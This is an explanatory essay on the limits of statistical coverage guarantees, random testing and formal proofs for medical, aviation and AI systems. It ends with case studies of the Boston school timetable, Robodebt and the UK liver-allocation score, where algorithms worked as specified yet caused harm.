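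Such differences occur in practice. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* (Barmandah, Bawazir and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner that can be dangerous if a patient takes too much or too little. Conformal ranges with a 90% target contained the right dose for 89.8% of the 1,207 test patients, but for only 62.5% of patients recorded as "African-American" and 69.2% of those recorded as "Black or African American". These groups are small, with 107 and 255 patients in the whole dataset and about a fifth of them in the test set, but both shortfalls remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many groups. The conformal method gave all groups ranges of almost the same width, about 38 mg a week.

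Barmandah and colleagues also tried NGBoost, which estimates a separate spread for each patient and has no distribution-free guarantee. Its ranges covered 89.0% of patients overall, and 79.2% and 86.5% of the same two groups. NGBoost therefore came closer to the 90% target for the patients whom the method with the guarantee covered worst. This is a weak argument against calibration, because uncalibrated ranges from a set of five neural networks, also meant to cover 90% of patients, covered only 24.9%.

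Coverage can also depend on the diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues applied conformal prediction to photographs of seven skin conditions and met the overall target. Coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common condition, and below it for the other six, including melanoma.

For features that vary continuously, such as weight or a blood value, no method can usefully provide the obvious remedy, a 90% guarantee for each patient given that patient's exact features, without further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate the known result that such a guarantee would require ranges of infinite average length for almost every patient.

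Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this roughly as follows. For any patient x and any outcome y, the data might come from a population in which patients exactly like x always have outcome y but are so rare that none has turned up yet. No method can tell this population from one without such patients. For the guarantee to hold in both populations, a method must include y in the range for x at least 90% of the time. The same is true of every other outcome, however absurd, so the range must include practically everything.

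A weaker promise also fails. Barber and colleagues considered 95% coverage for every subgroup, however defined, that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude solution is to give everyone a 99.5% range, since the misses would then be at most 0.5% of the population and so at most 5% of any such subgroup. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better.

The guarantee can hold within particular groups if someone names them in advance. The hospital computes a separate q for each group from that group's own calibration patients, and the full guarantee then applies to each one. *With Malice Towards None* (2019) recommends equal coverage of this kind as a matter of fairness. Groups for which the model predicts poorly get longer ranges, and the paper treats this as a reason to collect more data.

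Calibrating separately for each group requires data on each group. At 90% coverage, a group with fewer than nine calibration patients gets an infinite range, and a hospital that doesn't record ancestry cannot calibrate by ancestry. Mehrtens and colleagues add that separate calibration data for each combination of attributes may be hard to find for rare conditions, and that such data might be more useful for training the classifier.

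Real groups also overlap, since a patient can be both over 70 and diabetic. According to *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023), the established method for separate groups is exact but does not allow overlaps, and the paper offers one that does. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this to overlapping groups that depend on both features and outcome, such as older patients who turn out to have melanoma. The guarantee still covers only the groups that someone specified, so a regulator who accepts conformal coverage as evidence should ask which groups those were.

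### Coverage after conditions change

The guarantee no longer applies once new cases stop being exchangeable with the calibration set. If the group with 70% coverage in the earlier example grows from 20% to 60% of patients, overall coverage falls to 80%, even though the model works as well as before in each group.

Mehrtens and colleagues tested such a change in the mix of cases and a change of clinic. They trained networks to recognize tumors in tissue images from three clinics and calibrated them on 1,000 images. Coverage met the target on other images from the same source but missed it when they changed the proportion of tumor images. Coverage also missed the target at two new clinics until they recalibrated on 1,000 local images.

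The size of the drop varies. In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, a classifier with a 90% target had 90.4% coverage on its original data and 84.2% on a dataset from other devices. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification*, a study of pancreatic cancer, reports at most about 85% coverage for a 95% target on a different group of patients, even with a correction for the shift between groups.

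Coverage can drop much further. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease on data from a hospital in Vellore, India, with a 90% coverage target. Coverage was 80% to 98% on held-out patients from Vellore but 21% to 25% on 97 patients from Boston. The test was deliberately harsh. Seven of the 24 features were missing from the Boston data, so Eniolade filled in typical values from Vellore, and 24% of the Boston patients had the disease, compared with 62.5% in Vellore. Coverage shouldn't be expected to fall this far at every new hospital, but all five models had ranked the Vellore test patients perfectly by risk, which gave no sign of trouble elsewhere.

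*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) is the most informative study because it measures how the same event affected different tasks. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on records from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on later ones, repeating the process 50 times. The target was again 90%, but average coverage in the later period ranged from 12.4% to 99.9%. Three tasks lost more than 70 percentage points, while the other five lost between 0.1 and 18.5. Each calibration set had more than 35,000 records, so a lack of data does not explain the failures.

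In Lee's data, the worst failures tended to occur where a model relied heavily on a single feature, such as a document number that took new values after the split. This pattern was strong for gradient-boosted trees and weak for neural networks. Three standard tests for distribution shift did not help identify the vulnerable tasks, because they detected shift in all eight.

These results are consistent with the theorem, because its assumption was false each time. But they mean a regulator can't just subtract ten points from the stated coverage to allow for changing conditions. The operator has to measure coverage in use, and this requires knowing the right answers, which may arrive late or never.

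Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026), in *The dashboard says "perfect"*, looked for warning signs that can be measured without knowing the right answers. They calibrated network-attack detectors on one year's traffic and ran them on another's. Coverage fell as low as 1.6%, against a target of 90%. A common method of estimating accuracy from a model's own confidence predicted 100% accuracy for a model that missed every attack. The only reliable signal was the *abstention rate*, the share of cases in which the conformal method gave no definite answer. It provided the right warning in all 12 trials.

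That signal may not work elsewhere. In Lee's three worst tasks, the prediction sets shrank while coverage collapsed, so the models became more confident as their error rates rose. One of Eniolade's models gave one definite answer for every Boston patient and was right for 23.7% of them, the same share it would have got right by declaring everyone ill.

Another option is to adjust the prediction sets automatically. Lee tested a method that widens them after misses and narrows them after successes. It recovered 47 to 72 percentage points of coverage on the three worst tasks. On one of those tasks, however, it restored the guaranteed coverage only by expanding the sets to include at least 74% of the 459 possible labels, which made the predictions useless.

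### Testing on a defined domain

If a proof guarantees so little under new conditions, a regulator could require evidence from the conditions of use. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) proposed this in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, and they compare their approach to randomized trials of medicines. They were responding to a draft of the EU's AI Act, which they thought demanded extensive documentation but set no testable level of quality. The final Act does include a duty of accuracy.

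The developer would first define the application domain precisely enough that an independent engineer could draw random cases from it. For an X-ray classifier, the definition would specify the machine, how patients are positioned and the population. A risk analysis would then set minimum performance levels, including levels for non-discrimination where relevant. Someone would then test the finished system on independent random cases from that domain. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because information about them eventually leaks into training. They also reject rules about "representative" training data, since only a test of the finished model can show how it behaves.

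Passing a test gives a guarantee of the same form as the others. If a system has a failure rate of p, the probability that it gets through n independent random cases without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%. So 299 cases without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%, assuming future cases come from the same domain as the test cases. The calculation is the same for a neural network, a solver or a queueing model. Similarly, bank supervisors have long expected lenders to compare their models' forecasts with outcomes.

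The number of cases needed can become prohibitive. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 cases without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. Each group that needs its own guarantee also needs its own sample. Nessler and colleagues consider a large effort unavoidable for many applications. They would let a developer use some synthetic cases, or sample critical situations more heavily, if the developer can justify doing so mathematically.

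Defining the domain is also difficult. Nessler and colleagues concede that no formula can describe every realistic case and its probability, so the definition has to be a written account of how to draw a sample. Such an account at least shows the limits of the evidence. For the kidney models, it would have specified patients at one hospital in Vellore, and a buyer in Boston would have known that the test didn't apply. But the world can also change within a domain, as it did in 2020, and Nessler and colleagues call certifying systems under distribution shift an unsolved problem.

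The proposal fits best when the system stays the same after the test. Any update can make performance better or worse, and only a new test can show which. Nessler and colleagues would tolerate a few small, controlled updates between full assessments. They see no way to test in advance how a system will behave if it keeps learning in use.

Random testing also cannot measure resistance to deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for inputs that a random sample would almost never contain. Nessler and colleagues see the same difficulty with chatbots. A tester can measure how well a chatbot answers typical first questions, but when a user keeps rephrasing a request until the chatbot gives a forbidden answer, those requests are no longer random draws from any domain.

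## What a proof about software or a neural network promises

In *formal verification*, an engineer proves that a program meets its specification on every input the assumptions allow, including those an attacker would choose. The permitted chance of failure, δ, is zero. Random testing, by contrast, cannot rule out a failure on an untested input. However, the proof is about a mathematical model of the program and of the machine that runs it.

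Suppose a patient monitor averages two blood-pressure readings, a and b, where a is the lower one. The specification requires the result m = (a + b) / 2 to lie between the two readings, and the proof takes one line:

2a ≤ a + b ≤ 2b, so a ≤ m ≤ b

This is correct for ordinary numbers. But if the monitor stores numbers in eight bits, it can't represent anything above 255, and larger sums start again from zero. Readings of 100 and 200 then add up to 44 instead of 300, and the monitor displays an average of 22. The proof is valid, but its model of the program left out the eight-bit limit. If the model had included it, the proof would have failed at the addition and the engineer would have found the bug. The specification is also weak, since a program that always returned the lower reading would satisfy it.

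Proofs about real programs can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, so engineers write them in a *proof assistant*, such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Lean. A proof assistant accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. The *trusted base* is everything unproved that must be right for the guarantee to hold in practice. It includes the specification, the models of the programming language and the hardware, the proof checker, and any unverified code the program relies on.

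### What the CompCert and seL4 theorems cover

A *compiler* translates source code into instructions for a processor, and a bug in the compiler can introduce errors into a program whose source code is flawless. CompCert is a compiler for the C language, intended for software on which lives depend. Its developers proved that for every source program S, if the compiler produces code C from S without reporting an error, then the observable behavior of C matches or improves on a behavior that S allows. ("Improves" covers source programs with errors such as division by zero, where the compiled program may do something more sensible than fail.)

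CompCert's manual defines observable behavior as the program's inputs and outputs and whether and how it terminates. This excludes running time and memory use, so a compiled program that misses a deadline does not contradict the theorem. The compiler also preserves bugs, so if the source code doubles a dose, the compiled code will too. But a property proved about the source program's behavior also holds for the compiled code, which is useful in fields such as aviation, where the rules accept some proofs in place of tests.

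The proof covers the parser and 15 translation steps, including all the optimizations. It leaves out the preprocessor, some simplifications of the source code, and the assembler and linker that produce the final file. The developers estimate that about 90% of the compiler's algorithms have a proof. In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) looked for places where errors could still lead to wrong code and found possible weak points ranging from the mathematical models of C and assembly language to the way the compiler calls outside algorithms.

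seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. Its central theorem, completed in 2009, is that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes and nothing else. This rules out whole classes of errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer. Further theorems cover the binary code that the processor runs and the kernel's security. Under the security theorems, a program can't change data without authorization, interfere with another program's access to resources or learn its secrets. seL4's developers warn that not every property is available on every platform and configuration. Versions for several processor cores, for example, have been in use without a proof, so a buyer of a product that "runs seL4" needs to ask which version.

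seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers have not proved. On ARM processors this includes about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines of boot code, the management of caches, and the hardware itself. The proofs also assume that devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality theorem does not cover timing, so an attacker might still infer a secret from how long an operation takes. An inspector can work through a list like this item by item, which is impossible for the thousands of lines of code that the proof replaces.

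### Where testers found bugs

If these proofs work, testers should find bugs only outside the proved parts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran the best-known test of this in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They wrote a program that generates random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their results. A compiler that disagreed with the rest was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at least once.

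CompCert also had bugs, but in different places. Six were in front-end code that nobody had verified. Another two came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which lacked a limit on the size of one number in an instruction. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's optimization stages, where all the other compilers had them. They then tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and never found it producing wrong code. The random programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the tests provide no evidence about those features. But the tests concentrated on the optimization stages, which makes the lack of bugs there more convincing.

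In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep records consistent across several computers despite crashes and delays. They read the code, fed the systems faulty network traffic and disk errors, and spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols. They found none there, although a separate analysis found many such mistakes in mature unverified systems.

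Elsewhere they found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the *shim layer*, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and disk. Verdi's server, for instance, assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of a request arrived. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. A duplicated message could overwrite new data with old.

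Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of them could make the tools accept incorrect programs. The last two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once, which a user might well have expected. Nearly all 16 bugs were in a few hundred lines of code at the edge of the verified part. A regulator who receives a proof should therefore ask for tests of that code. The testing tool that Fonseca and colleagues built for this purpose can detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

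Later evidence mostly fits this pattern. seL4's developers report no functional defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code in more than 15 years of use. They have an interest in reporting this, but they also report small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code and the hardware assumptions.

A dispute over cryptographic software is less reassuring. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* acknowledges several bugs over nine years in HACL*, a verified cryptography library. The company wrote that nobody had found a bug in the verified code of its newer library, libcrux. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the company, then reported three. Two were in the specification of an encryption standard, where no proof could have caught them. The third was in a correctness proof that Cryspen's documentation described as complete. An authority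 that relies on a proof should therefore rerun it and check for gaps, rather than trust a product page that says "verified".

Trying to verify code for the first time can also expose bugs. *Do Unit Proofs Work?* (2025) used *bounded model checking*, in which a tool examines every execution of the code up to a fixed number of steps. The researchers wrote 73 small proofs about memory safety for parts of four embedded operating systems and found 19 new defects. These proofs are weaker than CompCert's because they can miss errors that occur beyond the step limit.

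### Proving a property of a neural network

A neural network's code is short and easy to verify, but nobody can write down what its weights are supposed to do. Verifiers therefore prove narrower properties, usually of this form:

for every input x in a region R, the output f(x) satisfies Q

R might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Q might be "the label stays the same". This property is called *local robustness*.

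A tiny example shows how such a proof works. Many networks are built from units that compute max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two upper limits shows only that y ≤ 2. The verifier then splits the region at zero. The second term is 0 when x is positive and the first is 0 when x is negative, so y ≤ 1 in both halves and the property holds everywhere. This is branch and bound again, and the number of splits can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

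The standard test case is a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the positions and movements of the aircraft. It scores five possible advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. Researchers check ten properties. One is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, at any distance, angle or speed within stated ranges. Early verifiers took days on some of these problems and never finished others. The 2026 competition for such tools allowed 116 seconds per problem.

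A proof of this property does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. The network could recommend the wrong turn, the sensors could misreport the other aircraft's position, or the pilot could react too late.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The networks and properties varied widely:

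| Task | Parameters in the network | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | Limits on the advice over ranges of five inputs |
| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | The certificate's conditions hold in every state within stated bounds |
| Screening of questions to chatbots | about 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the same label |
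| Image recognition with small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label is stable if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
| Image recognition with VGGNet16 | 138 million | The label is stable if selected pixels change, from one pixel to all 150,528 |

Only 18 of the 3,373 problems concerned the network with 138 million parameters, and changing a single pixel is a very small perturbation. The transformers have the same basic architecture as large language models, but their designers made them shallow and narrow so that verifiers might succeed. In the chatbot task, a language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that classifies those numbers.

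### Robust, but not necessarily right

A proof of local robustness shows that a network's answer is stable near a particular input, not that the answer is correct. A network that labels every skin photograph "harmless" is perfectly robust, because no change to the image will change the label. If a network mistakes a melanoma for a mole, a robustness proof for that photograph shows that it will make the same mistake on all similar photographs. The proof also doesn't cover the next patient's photograph, which will normally lie outside every region anyone has checked.

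Developers can measure accuracy and robustness together by counting the test images that a network labels correctly and whose labels a verifier proves stable. In one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, a network trained to make verification easier labeled 83.5% of images correctly, but only 66.0% were both correct and provably stable under changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A manufacturer that reports only robustness leaves out how often the network is wrong, which for the second network was more than two images in five.

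Rounding can also undermine a proof, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while the network, like most optimization solvers, uses floating-point arithmetic. In the 32-bit version, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format cannot represent the exact result. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network. If a proof shows that the correct label scores highest by a tiny margin, rounding can reverse the result on the actual device.

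The competition's organizers ran into this problem. Earlier editions tolerated small violations of the specification, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organizers ran every counterexample on fixed software versions and required the input to meet the specification exactly. They concede that borderline cases may still give different results on other systems. A proof intended for certification should either account for rounding or establish a margin larger than any possible rounding error, and it should name the software and hardware it covers.

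Verifiers make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One unfinished tool accounted for 955 of these cases, while the winner had one. These counts probably miss some errors, because a false report that a property holds is caught only if someone finds a counterexample. Some "verified" results are also not proofs. For large networks, two of the tools can switch to conformal prediction, which gives only a probabilistic guarantee. Another can report that a property holds based on sampled inputs and a search. The organizers' long-term goal is to require a checkable proof whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

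### Guaranteed safe AI

The 2024 proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues would extend such proofs to AI systems that act in the world. It requires a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which correspond to a verified kernel's model of the processor, description of correct behavior and proof assistant. People disagree about whether anyone can supply all three parts for more than a few narrow applications.

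The most serious objection is that the world model may be wrong. Engineers design a processor to match a written manual, but no such manual exists for a hospital ward. Even processor models contain errors. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official mathematical model of RISC-V processors while using it to verify an operating system (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). seL4's developers, who have more reason than most to promote formal proof, accept that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to validate them by other means.

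The usual reply is that a world model can use cautious limits instead of exact predictions. An insulin pump's model could let blood sugar fall at any speed up to a stated maximum, and a proof would then cover every patient within that limit. The pump could also monitor the actual speed and sound an alarm if it exceeded the maximum. This is a good answer for devices with a few measurable quantities, but if the maximum is set too high, no dose is provably safe and the pump can never deliver insulin.

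Specifications can be similarly difficult to write. A safe range for blood sugar is easy to write as an inequality, but there is no accepted mathematical definition of harm for an assistant that gives advice on any subject. Restricting the method to narrow tasks avoids the problem but leaves out general-purpose systems, whose behavior is the hardest to predict.

The third objection, that verifiers cannot handle the largest networks, has a stronger reply. If an AI system attaches a proof to each controller or program it designs, a checker can check the proof without examining the network, as it could when a neural network supplied multipliers with the clinic's staffing plan.

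Small versions of the whole scheme already exist. The control tasks in the 2026 competition combine a controller, a model of how the controlled object moves and a safety condition, but they have only two to six state variables. Another benchmark requires a proof that a drone's controller is stable. Its world model is a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion, so the proof would apply to the approximation, not to the drone. Verifiers have improved more than the other two parts, largely because AI systems have learned to write proofs.

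### Proofs written by AI

In 2026, a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C to Lean, passed its test suite and proved the new code correct, as Lean (2026) describes. One of the main theorems is

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for every x up to a size limit. This rules out any loss of data when the same library compresses and decompresses a file. Taken alone, it would also hold for two programs that return their input unchanged and compress nothing.

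kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library in April 2026. An AI agent ran it more than 105 million times on deliberately malformed inputs. The agent found no memory errors in the library's own code, which is partly due to the Lean language itself, since its design prevents many such errors even in code without proofs. It did find two bugs elsewhere. The part that reads archive files, which had no proofs, trusted the size stated in a file's header and could run out of memory.

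The other bug was in the trusted base, in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. When a file's stated size was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program could write far past the end of the reserved space. The blood-pressure monitor had the same error on a smaller scale.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich chose a harder target, the teaching operating system xv6, whose kernel has 6,657 lines of code. With AI agents writing the proofs, they needed 102 days, including the time to develop the method, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. They also found 11 bugs in xv6. The proofs specific to the seL4 kernel took about 11 person-years. The two kernels differ too much for an exact comparison, but proofs clearly take much less effort than they used to.

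People still did much of the work on xv6. The two researchers designed the overall approach and were heavily involved in the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Rocq checks the proofs, so the researchers did not have to read them, but they had to make sure the final theorem meant something useful.

That theorem covers the system down to the bytes the processor executes. If a user types "echo hello world", for example, the screen can show only "hello world" or one of several listed error messages. A system that never displayed anything would also satisfy the theorem, so the researchers ran xv6 to confirm that it produces output. They have not proved that programs keep making progress or that one program can't leak data to another. The theorem also assumes a stricter order of memory operations than the RISC-V standard requires,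 so it may not apply to every RISC-V chip.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) applies machine-checked proofs to AI-written repairs of ordinary software. The proofs are about a model of the repaired code, so testing and audits have to establish that the patch people run matches that model. A panel of language models audits the specifications, and the paper treats the panel's verdicts as evidence, not proof. For a regulator, this audit is the weakest part of the guarantee, because an AI system that misunderstands a requirement could write the wrong specification and then prove that its code meets it.

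When nobody reads the proofs, we rely more on the software that checks them. In July 2026 Lean (2026) fixed a bug in its proof checker that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of an AI model. Six days later it fixed a more serious one. According to the release notes (Lean, 2026), a malicious program could make the checker accept a proof of any statement, even under the procedure recommended for untrusted proofs. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, recounts from the Lean team's own report that Ramana Kumar had already exploited the bug in a published false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. An AI system had helped to produce the disproof.

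A second checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. Using two independent checkers makes such an error less likely but does not rule it out.

The proof may also rely on more than the checker. Lean lets users settle a step by running compiled code, which means the compiler must be trusted too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used this option to "prove" the theorem in a few lines, exploiting a text function whose compiled version gave a different result from its mathematical definition. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and the list for this false proof included the one added by running compiled code. An authority should ask for that list and rerun the proof with an up-to-date checker, preferably with a second one as well.

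These precautions don't help if the specification is wrong or incomplete. Making proofs easier to produce would let many more products qualify for an exemption, but it does little to help a hospital decide what its software should do. At the University of Yamanashi Hospital, an AI system might now prove within days that a rota program follows the written rules, but someone would still have to ask the head nurse what those rules should be.

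## Harm from algorithms that worked as specified

Boston's school timetable, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the UK's liver-allocation score all relied on rules that were wrong or left out something important. Boston used optimization, Robodebt used division, and the liver score is a very simple learned system, a statistical formula with coefficients fitted to patient data. None of them was a neural network. *Correct execution* means that a program does what its specification describes. A proof about the program cannot show whether the objective behind that specification is acceptable.

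### Boston's school timetable

In 1990 Boston sorted its public schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, so that one bus could serve up to three schools in a morning. By 2017 about 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although pediatricians recommend 8:30 or later for teenagers. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe the software they built at MIT to redesign the bus routes and then the start times.

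The routing software assigns students to stops and links the stops into trips. It draws up several sets of trips for each school, then picks one set per school so that buses can serve one school after another. The district took 50 buses off the road in 2017 and saved almost $5 million a year without lengthening the average ride. According to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, a joint account by the district and MIT, the schools used the algorithm again the following year.

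For the start times, the software minimizes a weighted sum:

total penalty = w₁ · penalty₁ + w₂ · penalty₂ + …

Each penalty measures one thing the district wants to avoid, such as high schools that start before 8:00, elementary schools that end after 4:00 or the cost of extra buses. The district sets the weight of each penalty. The software takes an existing timetable, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while all other schools keep theirs, and repeats this until nothing improves.

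A solver can prove that each of these small steps is optimal. The finished timetable also has a modest guarantee. If the software changes n schools at a time and finds no improvement, any better timetable must change at least n + 1 schools. But the timetable has no proven optimality gap. Bertsimas and colleagues state that their routing method does not guarantee an optimal solution, and that there are almost no good lower bounds for the problem. An exemption that required a proven gap would not have covered Boston's software as it stood.

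A better proof would not have prevented the problems with Boston's new school timetable. The Boston School Committee unanimously approved the reform on December 6, 2017. The proposed timetable would have cut the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 a.m. from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students leaving after 4:00 p.m. from 33% to 15%. It would also have freed as much as $18 million for classrooms. To achieve this, it would have changed the times of 105 of the 125 schools (84%), WBUR (2017) reported. Some elementary schools would have moved from a 9:30 a.m. start to 7:15, and some children would have finished as early as 1:15 p.m., according to Boston magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018*.

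Parents objected that they would have to pay for more after-school care, according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools reverses decision to change start times* (2017). More than 8,000 people signed a petition. In The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), the law professor Ellen Goodman writes that the NAACP and a group of civil-rights lawyers also opposed the plan because poorer households have less room to rearrange their days. On December 22 the superintendent withdrew the plan. In his letter, printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he conceded "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended".

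Boston is the mildest of the three cases, since the new timetable never took effect. Whether the plan was bad is also debatable. Under the old timetable, only 39% of white students, the best-served group, started between 8:00 and 9:00. Under the new one, about 54% of students in every major racial group would have. WBUR's *BPS reschedules start times parents push back* (2017) reported that many high-school families were celebrating. Joi Ito co-signed a newspaper article against the plan and later met its designers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he recalls that they showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all of whom were white, though only about 15% of families in the school system are. He came to think that the plan was better than the old timetable for most people.

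What the plan lacked was enough weight on stability. Bertsimas and colleagues list "limiting change from the current bell times" among the objectives their software can handle, and it takes only a penalty for each school that moves. Suppose one timetable needs 500 buses and moves 105 schools, while another needs 510 buses and moves 40. If moving a school counts as much as running w extra buses, the totals are

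500 + 105w and 510 + 40w

The first timetable is better if w is below about 0.15, and the second is better if w is above that. A solver could prove either one optimal, depending on the value of w, which somebody has to choose. Ito adds that the team could have ruled out extremes, such as a school day that ends at 1:30 p.m.

The district had asked families what they wanted, but parents disagreed even within a single school, and schools with more disadvantaged students had lower response rates. Each additional point of average satisfaction could require dozens more buses. The district therefore switched to broad goals that people found easier to agree on, such as later high school start times. The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018) concluded that the algorithm "had done all the city could reasonably ask".

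### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated system to claim back welfare benefits that it believed it had overpaid. The law ties these benefits to a person's actual income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total that an employer had reported for a longer period, often a whole year. If a recipient did not respond to a letter about a discrepancy, or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system divided that total evenly among the fortnights and recalculated the benefit, according to the official inquiry's account reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

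Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The system would calculate

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight

To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With no income, the person is entitled to A$500. With an imaginary income of A$1,000, the entitlement is

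500 − 0.5 · (1,000 − 100) = A$50

The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, bringing the bill to A$6,435, even though the person owes nothing.

Deanna Amato worked full time for the first six months of a tax year and then became a student on benefits, but the system spread her wages over all twelve months. In 2019 she brought a test case, and the government admitted the scheme was unlawful.

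An engineer could have proved that the averaged incomes always add up to the annual total, that the program always terminates, and that it applies the benefit formula accurately to the cent. The program would still have demanded A$5,850. To prove that this debt was correct, the engineer would have had to assume that people earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford checked this assumption for the inquiry, using government data on benefit recipients. He reports on Austaxpolicy that only about 3% to 10% of those with earnings had a stable income over the year, depending on the benefit.

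The software also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Verification could have caught errors like these, but a bug-free version would still have averaged incomes.

By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the new online process. The Mandarin's *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* reports that a federal judge later found the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector, and the press reported a young man's suicide.

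In late 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The public found out in December 2016, soon after the department started sending 20,000 letters a week. Newspapers reported many demonstrably wrong debts, and the country's main welfare council explained the effects of averaging to the minister, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. The inquiry's evidence later undid the first court settlement. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, which deals with the second settlement, Justice Beach (2026) calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

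### The UK liver-allocation score

Since March 2018, the UK's transplant service has used a *Transplant Benefit Score* to decide which patient on the national list gets first refusal of most livers from donors who have suffered brain death. (The most urgent patients come before everyone else.) The score combines 21 facts about the patient with seven about the donor. It is meant to measure how much longer the patient would live with this liver than without it, but it counts only the next five years:

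score = expected years alive out of the next 5 with the transplant − expected years alive out of the next 5 without it

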